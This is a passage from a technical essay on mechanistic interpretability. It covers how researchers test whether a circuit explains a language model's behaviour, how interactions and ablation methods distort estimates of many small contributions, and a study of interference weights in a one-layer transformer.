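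Researchers also compare circuits with random sets of the same size. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges, and every circuit beat all of its random sets. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for circuits that deal with whether something is alive, found that faithfulness differed by 86 to 94 percentage points between its circuits and random ones in four models.

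These comparisons confirm that the leading components matter, but they provide almost no evidence about the tail. In the 1,000-component example, ten random tail components contribute 0.005 if the tail is real and nothing if it isn't. The ten leading components contribute 0.5, which is far more in either case. A useful test of the tail needs much larger random sets. For example, 495 random tail components would contribute about 0.25 if the tail is real.

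Random sets also help show which faithfulness scores are effectively zero. *Query Circuits* (2025) searched for the circuits behind answers to individual prompts. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, random circuits had faithfulness scores of about 0.1 to 0.2, and so did the network without the circuit the search had found. On those benchmarks, a score of 0.15 for the tail alone would therefore be no evidence of a real tail.

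### Testing whole circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned several of these ideas into formal tests and applied them to six circuits. Two came from programs compiled directly into a transformer's weights, so the correct circuit was known. Researchers had found the other four in trained models: two in GPT-2 small, for the name task and Greater-Than, and two in smaller transformers, for continuing a repeated sequence (induction) and predicting a variable name in Python documentation.

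Their equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often. All four circuits from trained models failed, so the components outside them changed the results in a consistent direction. A real tail could cause this, but so could a few important components left out of the circuits, or the ablation itself. The test counts how often the circuit does worse, not by how much. A circuit that scored 0.001 below the model on every prompt would fail, but one that scored far below it on only 5% of prompts could pass.

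An independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the performance of the rest of the model is still statistically related to the full model's performance. The two were related for the name task, Greater-Than and the Python task, so removing those circuits left some relevant information behind. The induction circuit passed because the test detected no such relationship.

Their minimality test looks for unnecessary edges inside a circuit. The researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record the average absolute change in performance. They repeat this thousands of times, then compare the results with the effect of removing each of the circuit's own edges. The induction and Python circuits passed, but the other two contained unnecessary edges. Removing about 20% of the edges from the name circuit, or 50% from the Greater-Than circuit, made little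 difference to how closely it matched the model.

This comparison gives a noise floor from the trained network itself, which is useful for judging single edges. But it assumes the random paths contribute nothing. If the network has a real tail, those paths contain small real effects too, so the test would count the tail as noise.

Two further tests compare a circuit with random ones. The name and Greater-Than circuits matched the model better than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, though these random circuits probably often missed something essential. Removing any of the four circuits also did more damage than removing the same number of random edges from the rest of the network. When the random edges could come from anywhere in the model, removing the Python circuit no longer did clearly more damage.

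Méloux and colleagues point out that Shi and colleagues tested circuits that were already fixed, so the results don't include the uncertainty of finding a circuit. Bootstrapping the whole discovery procedure would measure this uncertainty. Repeating the selection on shuffled labels would show how good a result the selection can produce by chance.

### Showing that a tail is negligible

A test may find no significant tail because it used too few prompts. Shi and colleagues' equivalence and independence tests have this weakness, because a circuit passes unless there is significant evidence against it, and they didn't study how often a bad circuit would pass. Their equivalence test allows the circuit to lose to the model on up to 60% of prompts. With 50 prompts, a circuit that would lose on 65% in the long run would still pass more than four times out of five.

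Equivalence testing presumes that the tail's total is too large to ignore unless the data show otherwise. The researcher first decides which totals would be small enough to ignore, for example those between −0.05 and 0.05. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the tail's total and call the tail negligible only if the whole interval lies within those limits. This is the same as rejecting two hypotheses, each at the 5% level: that the total is 0.05 or more, and that it is −0.05 or less.

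| Tail's total (90% interval) | Clearly different from zero? | Within ±0.05? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (−0.11 to 0.15) | No | No | Too few prompts to tell |
| 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) | No | Yes | Negligible |
| 0.03 (0.015 to 0.045) | Yes | Yes | Real but negligible |
| 0.50 (0.37 to 0.63) | Yes | No | Real and large |

The power of a test is its chance of detecting something that is true. In the 1,000-component network without a real tail, the interval with 400 prompts extends about 0.13 on either side of the estimate, even if the errors are independent. This is too wide to fit within ±0.05, so the researcher has no chance of showing that the tail is negligible. Reaching 80% power would take about 8,500 prompts, or about 850,000 if the errors had a correlation of 0.1. Detecting a large tail can take far less data, and 400 prompts are plenty to detect the real tail of 0.495 if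 the errors are independent.

Tests of faithfulness have the same problem. Rai and colleagues resampled each set of 200 test prompts twice, compared the same circuit's faithfulness on the two samples, and found a median noise floor of 5.6 percentage points. The tail could therefore contribute a few points without being detected if a researcher measures the circuit with and without it on separate samples of this size. Using the same prompts for both measurements and calculating the error from the differences should usually be more precise, because variation that affects both equally cancels.

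## Removing many small components together

The most direct test of a tail is to ablate all of it at once and measure how much of the behaviour disappears. In the 1,000-component example, where effects are additive, ablating the 990 tail components lowers the logit difference from 0.995 to 0.5 if the tail is real. If it isn't, the logit difference is already 0.5 and doesn't change. Once the researcher has chosen the leading components, the test takes two runs per prompt, however many components the tail contains.

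In a real network, removing many components together can have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their individual scores, because a component's effect may depend on which other components are still working.

### How effects fail to add up

Let $Y$ be the logit difference of the intact model, and $Y_A$, $Y_B$ and $Y_{AB}$ the logit differences after ablating component $A$, component $B$ or both. Each component's score is the drop it causes alone, so $s_A = Y - Y_A$ and $s_B = Y - Y_B$. The joint effect is

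$$Y - Y_{AB} = s_A + s_B + I_{AB}, \qquad I_{AB} = Y_A + Y_B - Y - Y_{AB}.$$

The interaction $I_{AB}$ is how much removing $B$ increases $A$'s effect, and it stays the same if $A$ and $B$ are swapped.

The interaction is positive when components back each other up. Suppose the output is $a + b - ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are 1 if their component is working and 0 if it isn't. The output is 1 if at least one component is working and 0 if neither is. Removing one component changes nothing, so each scores 0 alone, but removing both lowers the output by 1, so the pair scores 1. If a tail consisted of such pairs, every component in it would score 0, but removing the whole tail would destroy the behaviour.

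The interaction is negative if each component has an effect only when the other is present. If the output is $ab$, each component scores 1 and the pair also scores 1, so the interaction is $1 - (1 + 1) = -1$.

A larger set $C$ has an interaction for every pair, every triple and every larger group $T$ inside it:

$$Y - Y_C = \sum_{c \in C} s_c + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\ |T| \ge 2} I_T.$$

Interactions matter in a tail because 990 components form 489,555 pairs. If each pair had an interaction of one millionth, the pairs would add about 0.49 to the joint effect, as much as all 990 single effects together. Nobody could measure an interaction that small for any particular pair, since it is 500 times smaller than a single effect, which is itself too small to detect with 400 prompts.

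Researchers have found that removing components together can have a much larger or much smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. In the name task, heads called name movers copy the right name to the output, and backup heads do more of this copying when the name movers are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that ablating the three name movers in GPT-2 small lowered the model's margin for the right name by 0.28, from 2.57. Ablating them together with their eight backups lowered it by 1.30, while the effects of ablating each of the eleven heads alone add up to 0.67.

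*Accordion* (2026) describes the opposite case in a language model that runs some of its layers a second time. Removing the second pass from layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time produced increases in prediction loss that add up to 24.65 thousandths of a nat per token, but removing all three together raised the loss by only 8.07. The joint effect was 15–33% of the sum of the individual effects in four of the study's eight comparisons, and within 4% of the sum in the other four. Summing individual effects can therefore give an estimate that is nearly right or several times too large, even within the same study.

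### Ablating every head on the name task

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* includes a joint ablation of every attention head in GPT-2 small. The researchers used 1,000 prompt pairs for the name task. They replaced each ablated head's output with its output on a prompt that had the same template but new names, none repeated. Ablating the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44.

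If the two groups' effects were additive, ablating all 144 heads would have lowered the logit difference by 6.19. It fell by only 3.68. Ablating all the heads lowered it less than ablating the circuit alone, both on average and in 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The interaction between the two groups was −2.52, with a 95% interval of ±0.08, so the choice of prompts can't explain it.

The 118 outside heads therefore raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is missing, pushing the model towards the wrong name. A single head's effect can also change sign. Head 2 in layer 11, one of the backup heads, lowers the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model but raises it by 0.24 once the three name movers are removed.

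As a result, "the tail's contribution" has no single value here:

| Measurement of the 118 outside heads | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove them from the intact model | 1.44 |
| Restore them after ablating all 144 heads | −1.08 |
| Average of these two effects | 0.18 |
| Subtract the 26 circuit heads' single scores from the total effect | −1.98 |

The 1.44 measures what an explanation loses by leaving these heads out, while the −1.08 shows whether they can do part of the task without the circuit. The last row is the remainder test described earlier. It fails because the circuit heads also interact with each other. Their individual scores add up to 5.66, but removing them together causes a drop of 4.75.

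The 118 heads also include some medium-sized ones. The study ranks seven of them among the top 26 heads by single score. These seven must each score between about 0.06 and 0.29, with a total between 0.7 and 1.1, given the scores of the circuit heads ranked just above and below them. They could therefore account for much of the 1.44. Testing for a tail of very small contributions would require moving these seven to the leading group and ablating the remaining 111.

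That would be feasible with 400 prompts. The interval of ±0.08 around 1.44 implies that the joint effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of about 1.3. The standard error would then be about 0.065, small enough to detect a tail of 0.495 easily.

### How ablation can create a tail

A drop in performance after joint ablation can come from how the components were ablated. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's value reduces performance. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later parts of the network need. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so the network treats the prompt as a different one or processes a combination of values that never occurred in training.

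Joint ablation makes spoofing more likely. Suppose each replacement shifts the model's running sum by one unit, in a direction unrelated to the others. Replacing 990 components then shifts it by about √990, or 31 units. If the shifts all pointed the same way, the total would be 990 units. Later layers may work normally after a shift of one unit but produce nonsense after a shift of 31. A group of hundreds of components that play no part in a behaviour could then seem essential to it.

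An intervention can also make single effects look more widespread than they are. Li and Janson tested this in GPT-2 XL with factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". They removed the subject from the model's input, then restored the normal output of five neighboring attention layers at the last word and measured how much of the right answer's lost probability this recovered.

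When the subject was removed by adding random noise, most layers seemed to contribute a little. Groups centered on layers 15–23 recovered 7.0% on average, and the best group overall recovered 20.2%. When the subject was replaced with a learned constant, the same middle groups recovered only 1.7%, while the best group recovered 42.6%. Noise leaves some information about the subject in place, so the two methods measure slightly different things. But someone who used only noise would have concluded that factual recall was spread over many more layers.

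### How replacement values can hide a tail

Replacement values can also supply the information that ablation is meant to remove. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, found a clear case in a network modeled on the fruit fly's visual system. The network has 604 types of connection between its cell types, and it estimates how things are moving. Dhawan kept a small set of connections, ablated the others, and counted the set as sufficient if the network still gave roughly the right direction and strength of motion on at least six of eight clips of moving stripes.

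With zero ablation, the best rankings needed a median of 320 of the 604 connections, and a ranking by gradient estimates needed all 604. Dhawan also ran a greedy search, which adds whichever connection helps most at each step. It found no sufficient set of 60 or fewer connections in any of the ten trained networks.

He then replaced each ablated connection's current with its average over the same clip. The greedy search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of only 4.5 connections, but just 3 of the 16 sets contained any path from the light-sensing cells to the output. In the other 13, the chosen connections could not have carried information about the clip from the input. The average currents differed from clip to clip, so the replacement values themselves contained information about how the stripes were moving.

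The figure of 320 is a poor estimate of how many connections matter. Dhawan reports only set sizes of 80, 160, 320 and 604, which suggests that he tested only widely spaced sizes. The rankings also use each connection's individual effect and ignore interactions, and setting hundreds of connections to zero may disrupt the network. The greedy searches are a fairer comparison because they differ mainly in the replacement values. They gave more than 60 connections in every network when the replacement values were zeros, and usually fewer than ten when they were averages from the same clip.

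### Comparing several kinds of ablation

To avoid this, Dhawan took the averages from other clips, in which the stripes moved in other directions. For the response to ordinary moving stripes, the two kinds of average agreed on about 16 of the 20 connections with the largest single effects, but the correlation between their full rankings was only 0.785. Leakage can therefore leave the leading components mostly unchanged while reordering the small scores, and a test for a tail is most sensitive to changes among those scores.

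If a tail appears under zero ablation but vanishes under averages from other prompts, disruption is the likely cause. If it vanishes only when the replacement comes from the same or a very similar prompt, leakage is more likely. A matched counterfactual can also leak. Li and Janson point out that its values still depend on the original prompt because the two prompts share most of their words.

Their alternative, optimal ablation, replaces a component's value with the constant that does the least damage:

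$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_c(x, a),\, M(x)\big)\right].$$

Here $M(x)$ is the full model's prediction, $M_c(x,a)$ is its prediction with component $c$ fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two predictions. The researcher finds $a^*$ by gradient descent. By definition, no other prompt-independent replacement does less damage on average, so any damage from zeros, averages or values from random prompts beyond that of $a^*$ must come from spoofing.

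Zero and mean ablation do much more damage than optimal ablation. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the median component's loss under optimal ablation was 11% of its loss under zero ablation and 33% of its loss under mean ablation. The difference persisted when Li and Janson ablated many components together. They searched for the best 1,000-edge circuit under each method, and ablating everything else caused 62% less loss with optimal constants than with averages, and 32% less than with matched counterfactuals. Much of the apparent tail outside these circuits may therefore be spoofing.

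If removing a tail still does substantial damage under optimal ablation, the tail probably carries information that the network needs. A small loss is harder to interpret. If a component adds the same amount towards the right answer on every prompt, optimally ablating it causes no loss, because the best constant reproduces its normal output. In the 1,000-component example, ablating a tail of such components would cause no loss, even though the tail contributes half of the logit difference. This problem is smaller on the name task, where the right answer changes from prompt to prompt.

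Optimal constants also need separate prompts for fitting and testing, because ablating hundreds of components means fitting hundreds of constants. The loss measures distance from the full model's prediction, so a component that hinders the right answer also scores as important. To show whether the tail helps or hinders the right answer, a researcher should also report the change in logit difference.

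### Using random sets

Random sets of the same size are sometimes a very low baseline. In a separate test on whole cell types, Dhawan kept only the cell types known to belong to the fly's motion pathway and checked whether the motion-sensitive cells kept their tuning. This set beat all 20 random sets of the same size in 35 of 50 trained networks, but it met the criterion for success in only four networks. The random sets scored zero in 989 of 1,000 draws, so almost any score above zero beat them.

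Removing random subsets of increasing size is more informative for a tail. If effects add up, the logit difference falls in a straight line as the subsets grow. If performance holds until most of the tail is gone and then collapses, the tail may contain backup components, or the network may have reached a state in which it can't function.

Researchers could distinguish these by patching the same components with values from a prompt that has the same names in the same roles but a different place and object. This replacement preserves the information the task needs, so a similar collapse would point to disruption.

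### Adding components as well as removing them

In the name task, removing a head from the original run and restoring it alone in the counterfactual run can give very different scores. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that removing head 9 in layer 9, a name mover, causes a loss of only 0.29, while restoring it alone causes a gain of 2.58. Head 5 in layer 5 shows the reverse, with a loss of 1.08 when it is removed but a gain of only 0.02 when it is restored alone. This head helps detect the repeated name, and the counterfactual prompt has no repeated name for the other heads to use.

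The gap between the two scores is an interaction between the component and the rest of the running sum. The study derives its size as

$$I = \delta_c^\top\, \bar{H}\, \delta_{\text{rest}},$$

where $\delta_c$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_{\text{rest}}$ is the change in everything else that joins it in the running sum, and $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature of the output over the range between them. The interaction is zero if the output is linear over this range. If the curvature stays the same, doubling both changes makes it four times as large.

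As expected, more similar prompts give smaller interactions. Across all 144 heads, the correlation between the removal and restoration rankings was 0.51 when the counterfactual used new names and 0.92 when it only swapped the two names. But a closer match between prompts can make the scores more additive by hiding part of the mechanism. Swapping the names still leaves one name repeated, so most of the machinery that detects repetition does the same thing in both prompts. Ranking by removal would then leave all four of the circuit's induction heads, including head 5 in layer 5, out of the top 26.

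Testing a method on artificial networks may also make it seem more reliable than it is. The study examined 129 programs compiled directly into transformers and found almost no interaction between components and the rest of the network in 99 of them. A method that only adds up scores could do well on such networks and fail on a trained one.

Measuring the effects of both removing and restoring a tail takes four runs per prompt: the intact model, the model without the tail, the model without the leading components, and the model without either. If the two effects are about the same, the researcher can reasonably report one number for the tail's contribution. If they differ as much as they do on the name task, both numbers belong in the report.

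### Averaging over contexts

Researchers who need a single number can average a component's effect over different choices of which other components are working. The Shapley value does this by removing the components one by one and averaging each one's effect over all possible orders. In the backup example, each component has an effect of 0 if it is removed first and 1 if it is removed second, so each gets 0.5, and the two shares add up to the joint effect of 1. For the 118 outside heads, the same average gives the 0.18 in the table, which is small because two large opposite effects mostly cancel.

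An exact calculation for one of $k$ components needs up to $2^{k-1}$ contexts, so it is impossible for a large tail. Liu and colleagues avoid the removals by computing path contributions. They gradually change the input from a baseline, such as a blank image, to the real input, and add up the gradient along each path through the network as the input changes. The contributions of all paths sum exactly to the change in the output. This method also gives each component 0.5 in the backup example, because the slope for each one falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the other is switched on.

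Liu and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts how cells in a mouse's retina respond to natural movies. Two hidden layers with 16 channels each give 256 paths to each output cell. For one cell at one moment, three paths reproduced its receptive field, the pattern of light and dark that drives the cell, with a correlation of 0.95. Over a whole clip, four recurring combinations of paths accounted for 88% of the variance in the contributions.

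These results suggest a short explanation, but many small contributions may still matter. Correlation compares shapes and ignores overall size, so the three paths could match the receptive field's pattern while supplying only part of its strength. Each of the four combinations also involves many paths, with between 15 and 70 contributing noticeably. Finally, the contributions describe the intact network, so removing the other 253 paths could change the output by much more or much less than the sum of their contributions.

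## A full measurement in a one-layer transformer

Most studies apply one or two of these tests to a few hundred heads or a few thousand edges. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a language model small enough to test much more thoroughly. They estimated how much each of its 331 million connections changes the output, ablated a random sample of connections one at a time, and removed up to 99% of all connections at once. This is probably the most complete published measurement of a tail of small contributions.

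The model reads English text and code as tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 4,096. It has one attention layer with four heads and one MLP layer. Both layers add their outputs to the model's running sum, which is a vector of 256 numbers.

### From 2.9 million parameters to 331 million weights

The model has about 2.9 million parameters, but a single one is hard to interpret because it usually involves one of the 256 positions in the running sum, which many unrelated signals share. The researchers therefore multiplied the model's matrices together until the running sum dropped out. If token $i$ writes the vector $u_i$ into the running sum, and the model reads the logit of token $j$ from it along the vector $v_j$, then

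$$w_{ij} = v_j \cdot u_i$$

is the amount that token $i$ directly adds to that logit wherever it occurs. This product is called a virtual weight. Virtual weights are the components in this study.

Neurons in the MLP respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers replaced them with the features of a transcoder. A transcoder is a network trained to predict the MLP's output from its input using a few active features at a time. This one has 4,096 features. The 5,120 inputs are 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions in the text. Multiplying these numbers gives the size of each family of weights.

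| What the weights connect | Number |
|---|---|
| Inputs to logits, directly | 21.0 million |
| Inputs to features, directly | 21.0 million |
| Features to logits | 16.8 million |
| Inputs to logits, through four attention heads | 83.9 million |
| Inputs to features, through four attention heads | 83.9 million |
| Inputs to inputs, setting how much each head attends to what | 104.9 million |

These 331 million weights, together with a correction for the transcoder's errors, reproduce the original model exactly. But they all come from a smaller number of trained parameters. For example, the 16.8 million direct weights from tokens to logits come from about 2.1 million parameters, so changing one of these weights in training also changes many others.

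### Why some weights should be useless or harmful

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Some of the features' directions must then overlap, so reading one feature also picks up part of the others.

The weights between such features overlap too, as Chris Olah pointed out in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023). Suppose a network with unlimited room would have used an ideal weight $W^*_{kl}$ from source $k$ to target $l$. If it has to squeeze the sources into overlapping directions $a_k$ and the targets into overlapping directions $b_l$, the virtual weight from source $i$ to target $j$ becomes

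$$w_{ij} \approx \sum_{k,l} W^*_{kl}\,(a_i \cdot a_k)(b_j \cdot b_l).$$

For directions of length 1, the term with $k=i$ and $l=j$ is the ideal weight. Every other term comes from a different connection, scaled by the overlap between the two sources and the overlap between the two targets. A pair with no real connection can therefore have a large weight. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 1/16, but among 4,096 targets, the one closest to a given source typically has an overlap of about 0.23 with it.

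Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, reproduced this in a network with 128 inputs and 128 outputs joined by a bottleneck of 16 dimensions. The function it had to learn uses only about 205 of the 16,384 possible connections. After training, the needed and unneeded weights overlapped in size, so no size cut-off could separate them. In a simpler network trained twice from different random seeds, the needed weights were clearly positive both times, while the unneeded weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. Olah and his co-authors call these results very preliminary.

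Turner and colleagues also discuss two ways to define an interference weight. The first compares each weight with its ideal value, which nobody knows for a real language model. They use the second, which counts a virtual weight as interference if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

A weight's effectiveness is how far it moves the output, in any direction. If removing the weight would take away an amount $a_j$ from each logit $j$, and $p$ is the model's probability for each next token, then

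$$F(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_p(a)\big], \qquad \operatorname{Var}_p(a) = \sum_j p_j a_j^2 - \Big(\sum_j p_j a_j\Big)^2.$$

This estimates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, between the outputs with and without the weight. For a weight that feeds a single logit $j$ from a source with activity $s$, it reduces to

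$$F(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big].$$

A large weight can thus have almost no effect if its target is never plausible when its source is active. Suppose one weight adds 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million, and another adds 0.5 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.3. The second weight is a quarter of the size but moves the output about 13,000 times as far.

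Helpfulness is how much the model's loss rises when the weight is removed. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. A rise of 0.01 nats means that this probability falls by about 1%. Let $t$ be the token that came next. For a weight that feeds logit $j$, helpfulness is exactly

$$H(w) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log\big(1 - p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\Big].$$

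With a positive weight and an active source, the first term is always negative, because raising one token's probability lowers the others. The second term is the benefit when token $j$ comes next.

The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model has to complete with "E" after reading "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. The second term is therefore always zero, and the weight can only do harm. It does very little harm because other parts of the model push "utions" down so far that the weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, and the other top tokens are also plausible capital-letter endings.

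If the contribution $sw$ is small, the formula for helpfulness becomes

$$H(w) \approx w\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[s(\mathbf{1}_{j=t} - p_j)\big] + F(w).$$

For a positive weight, the first part is positive if the model predicts token $j$ too rarely when the source is active, and negative if it predicts $j$ too often. If the model could adjust each virtual weight separately until the loss stopped falling, this part would be zero, helpfulness would equal effectiveness, and no weight would be harmful. Harmful weights are therefore a sign that the weights can't be adjusted separately or that training stopped too early. Stopping too early may explain some of them, because the loss was still falling when this model's training ended.

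### What the measurements found

The researchers estimated effectiveness for all 331 million weights over 537 million tokens. Helpfulness takes far more computation to measure for weights that don't feed a logit directly, so they measured it for a random sample of 7,765 weights. They removed each one separately over a billion tokens and computed a 95% confidence interval for each average. They needed that much text because a single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others.

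Of the sampled weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness, about 40% had a negative average, and 12.7% were dead. Noise alone would make about half of the live weights positive, so 47.6% is a poor estimate of how many weights really help. The intervals are better evidence, because noise would put about 2.5% of weights significantly above zero and the study found tens of percent there. Tens of millions of weights in the whole model therefore probably have a real, positive effect, compared with 2.9 million parameters in the original transformer.

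Harmful weights are nearly as common as helpful ones but much weaker. The positive averages in the sample add up to 1.44 × 10⁻⁴ nats and the negative ones to 1.12 × 10⁻⁵, about a thirteenth as much. In a second sample of 1,111 weights, which included many more of the most effective ones, helpful and harmful weights were mixed together at moderate effectiveness, but the most effective weights were all helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

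The effectiveness of the weights from "IN" to the logits is roughly lognormal and spans ten orders of magnitude, with a median one ten-thousandth of the maximum. The histogram has a single peak and no gap, so there is no natural cutoff between effective and ineffective weights.

To test many weights jointly, the researchers removed them in order from least to most effective and measured the loss on text they had not used to score the weights, which avoids the winner's curse. The intact model's loss was 3.38 nats. Removing 45% of the weights raised it by 0.00015 nats, removing 70% by 0.011, and removing 85% by 0.070. Removing 99% left about as many weights as the original model has parameters and badly damaged performance.

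So removing 232 million weights barely harms the model, but the most effective 3.3 million are not enough to maintain its performance. Disruption from removing so many weights at once may account for some of the damage at 99%, but it seems less likely to account for all of it, since removing 85% did so little harm.

### When an effect is practically zero

With a billion tokens, even an effect too small to matter can be statistically significant. Turner and colleagues therefore also classified the sampled weights using a region of practical equivalence. As in equivalence testing, they set a limit $\varepsilon$. They called a weight positive only if its whole confidence interval lay above $\varepsilon$, negative only if it lay below $-\varepsilon$, and practically zero only if it lay between the two.

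To choose $\varepsilon$, they started from the model's total improvement over guessing. Assigning all 4,096 tokens the same probability gives a loss of $\ln 4096 \approx 8.32$ nats, so the trained model's loss of 3.38 is an improvement of 4.94. Divided equally among the 331 million weights, this comes to 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ nats each.

The study also reports that the most helpful 2.43% of the sampled weights account for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and the most helpful 13.6% account for 99%. Dividing a group's share by its number of weights gives the group's average helpfulness per weight.

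| Sampled weights | Number | Share of positive helpfulness | Average helpfulness (nats) | Compared with an equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most helpful 2.43% | 189 | 90% | 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 46 times |
| Next 11.2% | 867 | 9% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 time |
| Other weights with a positive average | about 2,640 | 1% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1/27 |

By this standard, most weights with a positive average are negligible, even if their effects are real. But 2.43% of the weights in the whole model is still 8 million, nearly three times the model's number of parameters.

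A limit for single weights has to take the number of weights into account. The researchers also considered limits from a millionth to a ten-thousandth of the total improvement. Even the lowest of these, 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ nats, is about seven times the average score in the most helpful group. At least 86% of that group must therefore score below the limit and be discarded, although the group supplies 90% of the positive helpfulness.

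The 13.6% figure is less reliable than the 2.43% figure because it depends on where the last 1% of positive helpfulness falls, and that 1% totals only 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ nats in the sample. The negative averages add up to eight times as much. If even a modest part of that negative total is noise around zero, a similar amount of noise has probably been added on the positive side, which would make the last 1% look more spread out than it is.

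### Does the sum match the model's improvement?

If the effects of individual weights added up, the net helpfulness of all the weights would be close to the total improvement of 4.94 nats. The sample's net helpfulness is 1.33 × 10⁻⁴ nats, or 1.71 × 10⁻⁸ per weight. Multiplying by 331 million weights gives about 5.7 nats, 15% more than the total improvement.

The calculation is valid only if every weight had the same chance of being in the sample. The study describes the 7,765 weights as a random sample of all weights and mentions no weighting by family, whereas the researchers deliberately favoured the most effective weights in the sample of 1,111. However, about 13% of the sampled weights had no measurable helpfulness, while only 4.8% of all weights have an effectiveness of zero, and chance can't explain this gap in a sample of that size. The computer may have rounded some tiny changes in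 loss to zero, or the sample may have a different mix of families from the whole model. If the researchers had drawn equally from all six families, weights from features to logits would make up 17% of the sample instead of 5%. Weights that feed the logits directly tend to be more helpful, so 5.7 would then be too high.

Sampling error is also large, because 90% of the positive total comes from only 189 weights. Even if all 189 were equally helpful, chance variation in how many such weights entered the sample would give the estimate a standard error of about 0.4 nats. The 95% interval would then run from 4.9 to 6.5, which barely includes 4.94. The real interval must be wider, because the weights are not equally helpful.

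The sample could miss an even heavier tail entirely. If 3,300 of the 331 million weights each contributed 0.0003 nats, they would add about one nat to the total, but 93% of samples of this size would contain none of them.

Interactions make a close match even less meaningful, because they can make the sum of the single effects smaller or larger than the joint effect. Suppose ten weights each add 1 to the right token's logit, and all the other logits are zero. The loss is 0.17 nats. Removing any one of the weights raises it by only 0.24, which gives a sum of 2.4, but removing all ten raises it by 8.1. The sum is too small because the model already gives the right token a fairly high probability, so losing one weight has little effect. When a signal has to pass through two weights in a row, the sum is too large because it counts the same benefit twice. This model has many such chains, from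 tokens to features to logits, and the two errors may partly cancel.

The sum and the improvement are therefore of the same order, which would be surprising if the measured effects were mostly noise, but this doesn't establish that the effects are additive. The pruning results allow another rough comparison. Scaled to the whole model, the last 1% of positive helpfulness comes to about 0.06 nats, and removing the least effective 85% of the weights together raised the loss by 0.07. The two groups differ, since one is ranked by helpfulness and the other by effectiveness, but the combined effect of the weakest weights doesn't seem to be many times larger than the sum of their individual effects.

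### What single-weight ablations leave out

Ablating a single input can be misleading when another input cancels it. One feature in the model is active on line breaks in code, but its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two inputs almost exactly offset each other (as one rises by 1, the other falls by 0.993). Removing only one would leave the other with nothing to cancel it, so both could score as important even though their sum is nearly constant.

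Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, make the same objection to the earlier toy model, where the change in loss from removing each weight alone served as the true answer. They rebuilt the toy model with one change, holding fixed the matrix that compresses the inputs, and trained a ranking of its weights by removing many at once. The network reached a lower loss with only the top weights in this ranking than with all its weights, so removing harmful weights together can help, at least in the toy model.

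Nobody has tried removing all the harmful weights from the language model, because measuring the helpfulness of every weight would take too much computation. If the harmful effects in the sample are real and additive, removing all the harmful weights would lower the loss by about 0.48 nats. Noise inflates this estimate, so the true gain could be much smaller. Pruning by effectiveness doesn't test the estimate, because it removes weak weights, both helpful and harmful, and keeps the stronger harmful ones.

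The scores also leave out the transcoder's error, the part of the MLP's output that it doesn't reproduce. The researchers passed this error straight to the logits, so some of the 4.94 nats may come from it. The error could include small effects that the transcoder's features missed. The "utions" example doesn't depend on the transcoder, because it uses the direct weights from tokens to logits.

All of these figures also come from one way of dividing the model into components. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better basis would need far fewer weights.

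Finally, they trained only one model, with one layer and one seed. Tokens, unlike attention heads, keep their identity when a network is retrained, so researchers could train a second copy and check which of its direct token-to-logit weights agree with the first, as Olah and his co-authors did in their toy model. Larger models are harder to compare because the number of virtual weights grows too fast to score them all. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* that, in various large language models, a small subgraph, mostly from the early layers, can reproduce the most probable part of the output. There could still be a large tail of small, real contributions, because the loss depends on the probability of whichever token comes next, including tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

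## What a real tail would cost an explanation

When Turner and colleagues pruned their one-layer model, they had to keep the 99 million most effective weights to stay within about 0.011 nats of the original loss. Nobody could read a list that long. But a real tail doesn't by itself rule out a short explanation, because a reader may accept a larger error, and a long list sometimes has a short description.

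The question is easier to handle as a trade-off between length and accuracy. For each error $e$, let $L(e)$ be the length of the shortest description $d$ that reproduces the behaviour to within $e$:

$$L(e) = \min\{\,\text{length}(d) : \text{error}(d) \le e\,\}.$$

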